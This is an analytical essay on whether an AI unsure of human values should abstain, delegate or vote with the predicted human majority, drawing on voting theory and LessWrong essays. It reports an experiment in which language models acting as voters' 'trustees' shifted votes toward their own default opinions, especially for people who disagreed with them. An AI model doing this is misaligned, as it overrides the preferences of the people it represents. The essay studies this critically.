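# How an AI that is unsure of human values should vote: abstain, delegate, or predict the human result

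## The question and where it comes from

Groups of people settle many questions by voting, and an AI system that works among them could be one of the voters. If the system is meant to serve those people but has only a partial idea of what they value, it is not obvious what it should do with its vote. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems whose goals fit those of people. Much of the mathematics for solving it comes from voting theory.

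Suppose a robot that fetches coffee in an office has watched the people on its floor for two years. It knows who takes oat milk, who hates interruptions before ten and what to do when the machine breaks. It knows almost nothing about schools, pensions or noise at night, because none of that comes up in its work. The town is now voting on whether to close one of its primary schools, and the council has decided that robots can vote too. The robot leans slightly towards closing the school.

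The robot comes from Roger Dearnaley's *1. A Sense of Fairness* (2023), where it is called CoffeeFetcher-1000. Dearnaley does not specify what the vote is about, so the example here is a school closure.

### Value learning, corrigibility and deference

The robot is a value learner, an AI whose goal is to serve human values that it must infer from evidence and never knows completely. The evidence is whatever people do, choose, say and complain about. The robot uses it to build a model, which amounts to a set of probabilities, such as 99% that a particular woman wants her coffee black and 55% that the town would be better off without the school. The robot tries to bring about what people actually value and treats the model as its current best guess at that, so finding a mistake in the model helps it.

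An AI is corrigible if it willingly lets the people responsible for it correct it, overrule it or shut it down. Dearnaley's robot is more corrigible than any employee would be. It will shut itself down for recycling if it is shown evidence that the new CoffeeFetcher-2000 does the job better and more ethically. Value learning and corrigibility are separate properties, since an engineer might build an obedient machine that learns nothing about values. But they work well together, because a value learner can learn something about what a person wants when that person reaches for the off switch.

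To defer is to let someone else's judgement settle a question in place of one's own, which is more than taking advice. Suppose the robot hears that most teachers want to keep the school, and lowers its confidence in closing it from 55% to 40%. It has taken advice but still votes on its own view. It defers if it votes as the teachers would, whatever its own confidence.

A collective decision is any procedure that turns several parties' inputs into one outcome for all of them. The simplest case is a majority vote between two options. "The human vote" means the result of counting only the ballots that people cast.

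### Dearnaley's argument

Dearnaley, who describes himself as an engineer, posted the essay on 17 November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. It opens his sequence *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, which asks what goals an AI should have once we know how to set them, and especially whose interests it should count. He treats an ethical system as software for a society. A good one keeps the risk of catastrophe low and does not offend people's evolved moral instincts, above all their sense of fairness. He argues that societies that denied some people equal standing made those people very unhappy, which is ugly and, with modern weapons, also dangerous. He therefore gives every human rights and a vote, to a first approximation.

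He reaches the opposite conclusion for AIs because he predicts that an aligned AI would decline a vote if offered one, and would explain why.

The explanation starts from the fact that an aligned AI wants what people want. Its vote could only add a copy of something already in the count. A little arithmetic makes this exact. Suppose a society scores each option by adding up what it is worth to each of *n* people, and call the total *S*. A perfectly aligned AI values the option at the human average, *S*/*n*. Let *m* such AIs into the sum and the total becomes

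*S* + *m* × (*S*/*n*) = (1 + *m*/*n*) × *S*.

The same factor multiplies every option's score, so the order of the options cannot change. Dearnaley says that only the normalisation changes. With 100 people and ten AIs, scores of 51 for keeping the school and 49 for closing it become 56.1 and 53.9. A ballot, unlike a score, cannot be split 51 to 49, but adding a ballot that copies the human majority also leaves the winner unchanged.

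Real AIs model human values imperfectly. In *A Sense of Fairness*, Dearnaley describes the coffee robot's model of human values as sparse outside coffee and office life, and he concludes that including such a model in the decision adds noise. In the sum above, each AI now contributes the human average plus an error. Suppose the ten robots are the same make and all misjudge the school in the same way, putting keeping it at 0.3 and closing it at 0.7, when the true human averages are 0.51 and 0.49. Together they add 3 points for keeping the school and 7 for closing it. The totals are then 54 for keeping it and 56 for closing it, so the town loses a school it narrowly preferred to keep. With only one such robot, the totals would have been 51.3 to 49.7, and the school would have stayed open.

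This is the weaker half of the argument. Input that carries error may also carry information, and calling the robot's vote noise makes most sense if the count was already right without it. A commenter on *Sympathy for the Model or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*, another LessWrong post, states this premise explicitly, arguing that giving an AI moral weight of its own would add a poor copy of people's moral weight to a calculus that is already an accurate copy. If the calculus is accurate, that must be right. But a town's ballots may not accurately record what would serve the town, and where they don't, another voter with a flawed but independent view might improve the result.

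The robot would be an inaccurate voter, and it defers because it knows that its model of human values is poor. It wants to serve people's real values rather than its model of them, so by its own standards someone else's judgement should decide the matter. Dearnaley thinks an AI with such a poor model must have this attitude to be aligned and corrigible at all, and he predicts that the AI "will defer to the most accurate model of human values available."

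### The three answers

In practice, he thinks, an AI in this position would do one of three things.

By default, the robot abstains by leaving its ballot blank, so the townspeople alone decide whether the school stays open.

If the robot has to vote, perhaps because the council fines robots that don't, it votes for the option it thinks most likely to win the human vote. It therefore predicts how the town will vote instead of judging whether the school should close. If it sees a 70% chance that a majority will vote to keep the school open, it votes the same way, even though it leans slightly towards closing it.

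The AI could also delegate its vote to a committee of the smartest AIs that are best informed about human values, which would vote as its proxy. This requires that such a committee exists and that the rules allow proxies. Dearnaley lists delegation as an alternative to the other two options but gives no rule for when an AI should prefer it to abstaining, even though a delegated vote, unlike an abstention, can change the human result.

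He still intends AIs to have some influence. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests that the most capable AIs should jointly hold a veto.

### What the argument assumes

Dearnaley assumes that the agent is aligned but leaves open how its makers achieved this. The AIs may be value learners, individually or as a group, or they may follow fixed rules or a very elaborate utility function, provided that people can still update them. He would take an AI's demand for rights as strong evidence that its makers had failed. But an AI's refusal of rights does little to show that it is aligned, because an AI with private aims could also abstain when it liked the likely result, or delegate its vote to a committee that shared those aims.

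The agent also has to know how inaccurate it is, and general modesty is not enough because it must be unsure in the right places. Suppose the robot overhears three parents complaining about the school and becomes 95% confident that the town would be better off without it. The robot knows as little as before but now sees no reason to abstain, because it is poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated agent is 70% confident in its judgements, about 70% of them turn out to be right. Calibration is hardest to achieve where evidence is scarce, and those are the cases in which Dearnaley wants the robot to step back.

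The argument also assumes that better-informed systems exist and that the robot can recognise them. Dearnaley imagines a society in which superhuman AIs take part in a field of research on human values, though he expects these experts to disagree on the finer points. Recognising them is partly a judgement about human values, because it is easier to tell which of two advisers understands what a school means to a town if the robot understands something of that itself. There may also be no better-informed system. If the vote is about where to put the coffee machine, the robot may have the best model of people's preferences in the building, and the argument then gives it nobody to defer to.

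The last assumption is that people are voting on the same question. Abstaining counts as deference only if someone else decides, and predicting the human result requires a human vote. If a panel of ten software agents with no human members divides up computing time overnight and all ten abstain, the panel decides nothing. If all ten vote for the predicted human winner, they are predicting an imaginary poll, and no count will ever show whether they were right. Delegation does not depend on a human vote in this way, because the committee's task is to judge what people value, not how they will vote.

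### How Dearnaley came to this view, and who disputes it

The essay drew eight comments, and none of them disputes the three answers. The closest is a reader's objection that voting is "an extremely tiny part of group decision-making" and that groups hardly use it for anything important. Dearnaley replied that he had meant voting as shorthand for the more general problem of who counts in an ethical system and how much. The passage on the coffee robot is so short because he was not trying to write a theory of how to vote, and his readers did not examine it as one.

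He had earlier held nearly the opposite view. His ideas began as background for a trilogy of science-fiction novels, still unpublished, as he recounts in RogerDearnaley and Herd's *After Alignment*, a dialogue with Seth Herd, who also writes about alignment. For several years he assumed that AIs would have votes, and more of them than humans, in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence. He measured intelligence roughly by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so a model with a trillion parameters would get 12 votes for every 9 that went to a model with a billion. He dropped the scheme, and had to rewrite a good deal, when he noticed that a fully aligned AI would not want the extra votes and would have little use for even one.

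Herd agrees with him about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He thinks an aligned superintelligence needs no vote, and he sees no better arrangement than giving votes to humans and hoping they use them to give other beings good lives. He does not think this settles the matter for roughly human-level AIs. He expects that people will want such AIs as friends, and finds it "super creepy" to create friends and then deny them rights and votes. Dearnaley partly agrees. He says a society where stronger AIs keep order could safely build human-level AIs that are not fully aligned, and those might well want votes. The society would then need to limit them somehow, perhaps by capping their number or requiring that their opinions be diverse.

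So the two disagree mainly about minds that have interests of their own, which Dearnaley's argument about voting never covered. The coffee robot is far less capable than a superintelligence, but the argument still applies because the robot is aligned, which is all the argument requires. Herd's reservation would apply to the robot only if its makers had also given it interests of its own.

A reader of the dialogue went further and doubted that even a fully aligned superintelligence would refuse moral weight, since it might have an agenda of its own that didn't interfere with humanity's. Dearnaley answered that his claim was "more a prediction than a necessity", but then defined a fully aligned AI as one with no separate agenda, which makes the refusal true by definition. That definition settles what such an AI would want for its own sake, but not what it should do with a ballot. An agent with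 no interests of its own can still have a useful opinion about the school, and if voting would help the town, a selfless agent would want to vote.

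## Deferring to the votes people cast or to the values behind them

Whether the robot's vote would help the town depends on what counts as the right outcome, and Dearnaley's account of deference leaves room for two answers. On what can be called the ballot reading, the right outcome is whatever wins the human vote. If the townspeople vote to close the school, closing it is right because they chose it. On the values reading, the right outcome is the one that would serve the townspeople by their own values. Their ballots are noisy evidence of those values, because people misread leaflets, vote in a hurry and misjudge what they will want next year.

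If the robot should defer to the votes people cast, its own ballot can never improve the result, because the human result is right by definition and an extra ballot can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong. If the robot should instead defer to the values behind those votes, the human result is sometimes wrong, so an extra ballot could help or harm.

Dearnaley uses both readings within a few lines. Deferring to the best available model of human values fits the values reading, and so does the committee of well-informed AIs. The veto he would give the most capable AIs also fits it, because it would let them tell people that they don't really want what they think they want. Voting for the likely winner of the human vote, even though that winner may serve people badly, fits the ballot reading.

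The passage is still consistent if the human vote is the best available guide to human values, because an agent that served those values would then follow the vote. Whether it is the best guide depends on how often people vote for what would serve their values, and checking that requires a model of voting.

### A model of the vote

Suppose an odd number of people in a town vote on two options, and the underlying values favour one of them. Each person independently picks that option with probability *p*, their competence. The agent's competence is *q*. If its ballot creates a tie, a coin toss decides the result.

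In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how such a vote behaves without any agent taking part. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches one.

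Take three people with *p* = 0.7. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

So the majority is right 78.4% of the time, while each person alone is right 70% of the time. With five such people, the majority would be right 83.7% of the time. A large number of voters can make up for low individual accuracy. If each voter is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

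When *p*, the probability that each voter is right, is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If a misleading campaign lowers *p* to 0.4, a majority vote among three people is right only 35.2% of the time, less often than any one of them. Adding more such voters pushes the probability of a wrong decision towards one, as Strnad (2025) points out in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, a study of organisations whose members vote with digital tokens.

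A secret ballot does not guarantee that votes are independent, because two people who have never met may still have read the same newspaper. Suppose the local paper is reliable on five questions out of six, and on those each reader is right 80% of the time. On the sixth it misleads them, and each is right only 20% of the time. Average competence is still 70%, but a majority of three is now right 76.4% of the time, instead of the 78.4% it would reach if the votes were independent. No electorate of these readers can do better than 83.3%, however large it grows, because a bigger crowd of misled readers is only more certain to get the sixth question wrong. This example illustrates a more realistic jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a very large group does only as well as the evidence its members share.

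### When there is a right answer

These numbers are meaningful only if one option was right before anyone voted. If the AI defers to the votes people cast rather than the values behind them, no vote can be incorrect, so *p* doesn't measure anything.

Philosophers disagree about whether political questions have right answers of this kind. *The Metaethical Dilemma of Epistemic Democracy* considers three possible standards, taken from the political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann: moral realism, which holds that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks, and two views that base the standard on a society's conventions or on its majority. The paper suggests that all three may cause trouble for theories that defend democracy by the quality of its decisions. The values reading doesn't need a universal moral truth, because its standard is what the people concerned value. Whether the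 town would be better off without the school, by its residents' own standards, depends on class sizes, bus times, the budget and what residents care about, all of which are in place before polling day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require only that the right answer not depend on who votes or how the votes are counted.

Some votes have no correct answer. If a town is choosing between a green and a blue school gate, and people just like one colour or the other, nobody is mistaken. In other votes, it is unclear what question people are answering. In a presidential election, they might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the same ballot could be right about one and wrong about the other.

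Votes also settle conflicts of interest. Closing the school may help taxpayers without children and hurt parents, so neither option is best for everyone. According to Strnad, a vote pools information when there is a correct decision and everyone wants to find it, but at least partly adds up preferences when there is no correct decision.

Condorcet's idea can survive a conflict of interests if the right outcome is the one that is better for most people. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, reviews a variant of the theorem that allows for such conflicts. The arithmetic is simple if each person tries to vote for their own interest and succeeds with probability *p*. Let *s* be the share of residents who would benefit from keeping the school. Keeping it can then expect this share of the ballots:

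*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) = ½ + ½(2*s* − 1)(2*p* − 1).

If both *s* and *p* are above one half, so is the result, and the larger group can expect to win, but with a smaller lead. With *s* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.7, the school gets 54% of the ballots, so a 20-point lead in interests becomes an 8-point lead in votes. This also assumes that both groups are equally good at recognising their interests. Suppose the 60% who need the school realise it only 55% of the time, perhaps because they are busy, while the other 40% vote for their own interest 90% of the time. Keeping the school then gets 37% of the ballots, and the town closes it even though most residents would be better off keeping it.

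The problem is worse if voters are answering different questions. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in which option A serves 40% of voters and option B serves the other 60%. Everyone in the smaller group votes for their own interest, while everyone in the larger group votes for what they believe is the common good, which a fifth of them think is A. Option A therefore wins with 52%, although it serves a minority and only 20% of the population thinks it is in the common good. A value learner would be wrong to infer from this result that A meets most people's needs or that most people think A is right.

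### Is an aligned AI's vote only a copy?

Dearnaley's claim that an aligned AI's vote merely copies what is already in the count can also fail when people's interests conflict. The claim holds when a society adds up what each option is worth to people, but a ballot records only which option someone prefers, not how much they care.

Suppose 100 residents vote, and 55 of them favour closing the school because it would save each of them a little tax, worth 1 unit. The other 45 are parents who would each lose 3 units. Closing the school wins by 55 votes to 45. Its total value to the town is

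55 × 1 − 45 × 3 = −80.

A perfectly aligned AI, with no errors in its model, would value the closure at the human average of −0.8, so it would vote to keep the school even though most people want to close it. One such AI would make the count 55 to 46 and leave the result unchanged, but ten would produce a tie and eleven would save the school. The parents don't need to care three times as much for the AI to side with them. With a 55 to 45 split, it is enough for each member of the minority to care more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times as much as each member of the majority.

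Dearnaley could answer that the AIs should copy the ballots instead. If 100 AIs each copied one resident's ballot, the count would be 110 to 90, and closing the school would win by the same proportion. But these AIs would be voting for an outcome they know leaves the town 80 units worse off, which is strange for systems that want only what is best for people. The copy argument works for ballots only if "wanting what humans want" means copying their votes rather than their wishes.

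The counterexample assumes that one person's loss can be weighed against another's gain. Someone who thinks the right outcome is whichever is better for more people will side with the 55. Even someone who accepts this weighing should hesitate before letting the coffee robot act on it, since the robot would have to estimate how much each resident cares, and residents who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate. So a perfectly aligned AI's vote is not always redundant, but that doesn't mean a real AI should vote.

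### Delegates and trustees

Human representatives face a similar choice, which political theorists have argued about for centuries. They can act as delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or as trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest. The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, in which he told them that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

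A delegate defers to the votes people cast, while a trustee defers to the values behind them. The coffee robot acts as a delegate for the whole town when it votes for the predicted winner, but it would act as a trustee if it voted on its own view of the school. Dearnaley's robot won't act as a trustee itself, but it may let a committee of trustees decide its vote.

Several proposed AI proxies are delegates. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests using language models to learn each shareholder's preferences and vote on them, because fund managers cannot represent so many conflicting wishes. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses what people would choose to reveal to a personal AI proxy when decisions are subjective and have no true answer. A delegate is the natural choice for such decisions, since there is no independent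 fact for a trustee to get right.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested the same language models in both roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each person on 15 policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, which included vaccination, tariffs and carbon emissions. The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion, without assigning it a voter, and called this its default.

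As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would do if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome. If *w* is the weight on the short term, an outcome is worth

*w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score,

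and the trustee votes for the outcome worth more. The other version used scores for six five-year periods and multiplied the score for period *t*, counting from zero, by α to the power *t*, so that an α near 1 counts distant years almost fully. (The researchers also write α for *w*, where a high value favours the short term, yet their charts combine the two versions, so one formula probably contains a slip.)

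One of the imaginary voters is Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the status quo at 75 and 50. If the short term has weight *w* and the long term 1 − *w*, healthcare is worth 70 − 15*w* and the status quo 50 + 25*w*, so the trustee votes for healthcare if *w* is below one half. The researchers set *w* without asking Maria how much the future should count.

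Another is Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 and 90, and going without it at 50 and 40. The pension comes out ahead however the two scores are weighted, so the switch from her opinions to her interests changed her vote.

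The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the models' own defaults. The trustee figures give most weight to the long term.

| Votes matching the default | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
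| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |

All four models voted closer to their own default positions when acting as trustees. Average support for more immigration, which every model favoured by default, rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the change came from Republican and low-income profiles. Among profiles earning under $50,000, agreement with the default rose from 54% to 76%.

On the policies where experts agree, the same shift looks like an improvement. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with the experts among Republican profiles rose from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults matched the expert view on nearly all of these policies, so we can't distinguish a move towards the experts from a move towards the models' own opinions in this experiment. The results are consistent with an AI trustee pulling votes towards whatever it already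 believes, which works well where those beliefs are good. If so, the coffee robot would be a poor trustee in a vote about the school, even though it would be a decent one in a vote about the coffee machine.

Some of the trustee votes contradict each other. Fulay and colleagues also asked the models to vote on the reverse of each policy. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified organisms in food on behalf of all 100 profiles, and to ban them on behalf of about 97. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to produce stable scores. The two larger models showed wider gaps between the roles on contested policies, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and all four are now well behind the best available.

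The researchers acknowledge that the voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask Margaret how she would have voted or find out whether a pension would have made her life better. The study could measure how far the two roles diverge, but not how well either serves people.

### Paternalism and misinformed votes

The obvious objection to the values reading is that it permits paternalism. An agent that acts on its own understanding of people's values can set aside what they say and still believe it is serving them. In the experiment, the trustee models mainly changed the votes of people who disagreed with them. Margaret may know that a pension would help her and still oppose it on principle. The scores measured her benefit but did not clearly account for her principles, which are also among her values. Fulay and colleagues also warn that if AI trustees became common, the companies that supply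 the models would gain a great deal of power over decisions.

The reply is that the ballot reading makes the agent follow votes that rest on mistakes. If the town votes to close the school because a leaflet said it had 40 pupils, when it has 140, a delegate that knew the true number would still vote to close it. Fulay and colleagues compare this with sycophancy, where language models tell users what they want to hear, which pleases them at the time but may harm them later.

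I agree with the reply about the aim but not about the means. A robot that knows how many pupils the school has can publish the number before the vote. If people then change their minds, their votes will match their values, and the robot won't have overruled anyone. If they still vote to close the school, the robot has some reason to suspect that its model is missing something.

The values reading also doesn't imply that the agent should decide, because many people value running their own town. In the 55 to 45 vote, eleven perfectly aligned AIs could save the school and leave the town 80 units better off. But if being outvoted by machines bothered each of the 100 residents by 1 unit, the same amount each of the 55 stood to gain from the closure, the town would end up 20 units worse off.

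## When abstaining is better than voting

Even if nobody in the town minds robots voting, the coffee robot still has to work out whether its ballot would move the result closer to what the residents value or further from it. Most of the ways the residents could vote are irrelevant to this question, because the robot's ballot wouldn't change the result. For example, if the residents vote 60 to 41 to keep the school, it stays open whether the robot votes for closure, votes against it or abstains.

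A ballot is pivotal if it changes the outcome by making or breaking a tie. The robot's ballot matters only when it is pivotal, so the robot should decide as if it already knew that the residents were almost evenly split. That assumption may change its view of which side is right.

### One agent against one human

Suppose one agent of competence *q* joins the earlier group, an odd number of independent humans of competence *p*, and its errors are independent of theirs. The humans cannot tie, so the agent's vote can change the result only if they split by a single vote, such as two to one or 51 to 50, and the agent votes for the losing option. A coin toss then breaks the tie.

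When one side leads by a single ballot, it is right with probability *p*, the same as any one voter. This is because the ballots for the two options cancel in pairs, leaving only one. The result is the same whether three people voted or 3,001, so the agent should vote only if its own judgement is better than one person's.

The algebra agrees. Write the number of humans as 2*k* + 1, and let *C* be the number of ways to choose *k* of them. The right option trails by one vote with probability *C* × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*k*+1), and it leads by one with probability *C* × *p*^(*k*+1) × (1 − *p*)^*k*. The agent helps if it is right in the first case and does harm if it is wrong in the second. Because of the coin toss, each of these shifts the chance of a right decision by one half:

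change in accuracy = ½ × *C* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^*k* × [*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p*]

= ½ × *C* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^*k* × (*q* − *p*).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the agent raises accuracy if *q* is greater than *p* and lowers it if *q* is less than *p*.

Three humans with a competence of 0.7 reach the right decision 78.4% of the time. Here *k* is 1 and *C* is 3, so adding an agent's vote changes that accuracy by 0.315 × (*q* − 0.7). An agent at 0.6 lowers it by 3.15 percentage points, to 75.25%, and an agent at 0.8 raises it by the same amount, to 81.55%. The weaker agent is right more often than a coin flip but still makes the decision worse, because its vote counts as much as each human's.

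The size of the effect depends heavily on the electorate's competence. If 101 people each have a competence of 0.55, an agent that is ten points better raises the group's accuracy by about half a percentage point. If they each have a competence of 0.7, the same advantage raises the group's chance of being right by roughly 1 in 800,000, because such a group almost never comes within a vote of the wrong decision.

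Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose the robot has learned everything it knows about schools from one of the three residents and repeats her vote. Accuracy falls to 74.2%, although by the formula the robot's vote should make no difference, since its competence is 0.7, the same as everyone else's. The residents split two to one for the right option 44.1% of the time. In a third of those cases she is wrong, and the robot turns a correct result into a coin toss, which loses 7.35 points. They split two to one for the wrong option 18.9% of the time. In a third of those cases she is right, and the robot turns a wrong result into a coin toss, which gains 3.15 points, leaving a net loss of 4.2 points.

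When several agents could vote, whether they should abstain can depend on whether their errors are independent. The three residents voting alone are right 78.4% of the time. Adding four agents that are each right 60% of the time raises this slightly, to 78.95%, if all their errors are independent, although adding only one such agent would lower it. If the four agents are identical copies, they outvote the residents every time, and accuracy drops to 60%. Even copies that are right 75% of the time, which is more often than any resident, would lower accuracy to 75%. An agent that expects its copies to reason as it does should therefore consider what happens if they all vote.

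The test also changes when the number of humans is even. One extra ballot then matters only if it breaks an exact tie, and a tie is no evidence for either side. Without the agent's vote, a coin toss would settle the tie, so any *q* above one half helps. Four humans with a competence of 0.7 are right 78.4% of the time, the same as three, and tie 26.46% of the time. Adding an agent with a competence of 0.6 raises their accuracy to 81.0%. If the agent thinks that three or four humans are equally likely to vote, it breaks even at a competence of about 0.61.

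Dearnaley's noise argument therefore holds for a single agent that is clearly a worse judge of the question than the residents it joins, or that mostly repeats what one of them thinks. Errors in the agent's model of human values don't by themselves justify abstaining, since the residents make errors too.

### The swing voter's curse

A robot that is 90% sure of its view may still do better to abstain. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives an example in which a voter with that much confidence should abstain.

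The voters are choosing between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. The uninformed voters all think there is a 90% chance that the cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do.

Suppose only one of three voters is informed. If the two uninformed voters follow their beliefs, the status quo always wins and the group is right 90% of the time. If one of them abstains, the vote ties when the cost is low and a coin toss decides it, so the group is right 95% of the time. If both abstain, the informed voter decides and the group is always right.

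An uninformed voter should consider which option is better if her ballot matters, rather than which is probably better. If the cost is high, everyone else votes for the status quo and her ballot changes nothing. Her ballot can matter only if an informed voter has voted for the alternative, which happens only if the cost is low. So whenever her ballot matters, the status quo is the wrong choice, even though she thought it was 90% likely to be right.

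Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. A company that wins an auction for an oil lease has usually overestimated how much oil there is, because it outbid other companies that also had information about the oil. A sensible bidder allows for this before bidding.

Their full model has two options and two possible states of the world. Some voters are partisans, who each want one option regardless of the state. The rest are independents, who want the option that fits the state, and some of them know the state. Nobody knows exactly how many voters there are or how many are of each kind, and voting costs nothing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for either option is strictly better off abstaining.

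The proof depends on near-ties, as the test for a single agent does. All the informed independents vote for the right option, so in either state the wrong option is more likely to be one vote behind than the right one is. An extra vote cast at random is therefore more likely to change the result in favor of the wrong option. This argument requires uncertainty about the number of voters. Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2018) point out in *The Marginal Voter's Curse* that the curse need not arise if the total is known to be odd, because one voter then faces an even number of others and can only break an exact tie.

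Uninformed voters don't always abstain in this model. If one option has more partisans, some uninformed independents vote for the other to cancel the difference, and the rest abstain so that the informed can decide. In a large election, the number who vote this way equals the difference between the two groups of partisans. If there are fewer uninformed independents than that, they all vote for the side with fewer partisans.

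In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's illustration, 36% of voters are partisans of one side, 28% are partisans of the other, and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. So *u* is 0.324 and *d* is 0.08. About a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for the weaker side, even if they think it is probably the wrong choice, and the rest, about 24% of the electorate, abstain.

It would be alarming for a robot to vote for an option it thought worse in order to cancel the votes of people it had classified as partisans, since a value learner is supposed to serve those people too. There is some reassurance in the fact that, in the model, the winner of a large election is almost always the option a fully informed majority would have chosen. Partisans of one side still win if they are a majority by themselves. But the robot would have to tell a partisan from a parent who knows something about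 the school, and it doesn't know the town well enough to do that. It can abstain without making that distinction.

The curse also depends on the uninformed voter wanting the same thing as most informed voters. Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, add a smaller group of independents with the opposite wishes, who prefer whichever option the larger group would reject if it knew the facts. The informed votes of the two groups partly cancel out, leaving a margin in the larger group's favour. An uninformed member of the larger group who is indifferent between the options should therefore still abstain, but an equally indifferent and uninformed member of the smaller group should vote, because abstaining would leave the decision mostly to opponents. In some equilibria of this model, as many as two-thirds of the electorate are unhappy with the result.

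Whether an AI should defer to informed voters depends on whom it serves. A robot that serves the whole town has reason to abstain from a vote it doesn't understand. A personal assistant voting on behalf of one parent may have reason to vote if most of the informed voters are taxpayers without children.

### Whether people vote this way

In the 1994 Illinois election, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200, almost a third fewer, voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Those who skipped the amendment were already in the polling booth, and they hadn't run out of patience, since constitutional questions come first on the Illinois ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer present these figures as an example of behaviour that the time and effort of voting fail to explain but a lack of information might.

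Herrera and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that people become more likely to vote when they know more, including three studies that find a causal effect. This fits the theory, but it also fits simpler ones, such as that people enjoy voting more when they understand what they are voting on.

Laboratory elections can separate these explanations because the experimenter controls what each voter knows, but the results are mixed. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) reports that voters behaved strategically in experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey and by Morton and Tyran, but not in a very simple setting designed by Esponda and Vespa. People may also reach the right behaviour by using rules of thumb. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) cites experiments in which rules of thumb about the expected margin fitted voters' choices better than exact calculations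 of self-interest did.

### How much an agent must know in a large election

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's independents either know the answer or know nothing beyond what everyone believes. McMurray lets competence vary continuously, from no better than a coin toss to certainty, and asks who should vote when everyone wants the same outcome. People above a threshold of competence vote for the option they favour, and the rest abstain.

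The threshold levels off short of certainty as the electorate grows, even though in a country of fifty million, someone who is right 99% of the time can expect many others to know more. As voters become more accurate, a one-vote lead for the right option becomes much more common than a one-vote lead for the wrong one, but adding voters of the same accuracy doesn't change the ratio between the two. A near-tie therefore still gives a voter reason to doubt her own opinion, but that reason stops getting stronger as the electorate grows.

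If competence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the threshold for voting in a large election is 1/√2, or about 71%, and 59% of people vote. Average competence is 75%, so some people with below-average competence vote. In another of McMurray's examples, the issue is so hard that even the best-informed person is right only 51% of the time. The threshold is then about 50.3%, and 56% of people vote.

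McMurray's formula also provides a test for one agent joining a large electorate of unknown size. Let *a* be the share of ordinary ballots that are right. The agent should vote if

*q*/(1 − *q*) > √(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

The agent's odds of being right must exceed the square root of the odds for an ordinary ballot. If 90% of ballots are right, their odds are 9 to 1, so the agent needs odds of 3 to 1, or a competence of 75%. If 70% are right, it needs 60.4%, and if 55% are right, it needs 52.5%. The threshold is lower than in the test against a single human because the number of voters may be even, and an exact tie gives the agent no reason to doubt itself.

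A robot helps the town by voting if it is above this bar and by abstaining if it is below. McMurray shows that when all voters share one goal, the turnout that results from everyone following the threshold is best for the group. Making everybody vote would lead to worse decisions, because the count would no longer reflect people's own judgement of whether they knew enough. McMurray adds that a voter doesn't need to estimate the chance of a tie, because she can work out which kinds of people should vote for the group to decide well and apply that rule to herself. A manufacturer could do this calculation once for a whole fleet of robots, allowing for the errors they share.

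### When the size of the win matters

So far we have assumed that only the winner matters. Herrera and colleagues argue that the margin often matters too. US presidents who win by wider margins pursue larger policy changes, and under proportional representation every vote can shift the balance of seats. The town might likewise divide its education budget between higher salaries and smaller classes according to how many people vote for each.

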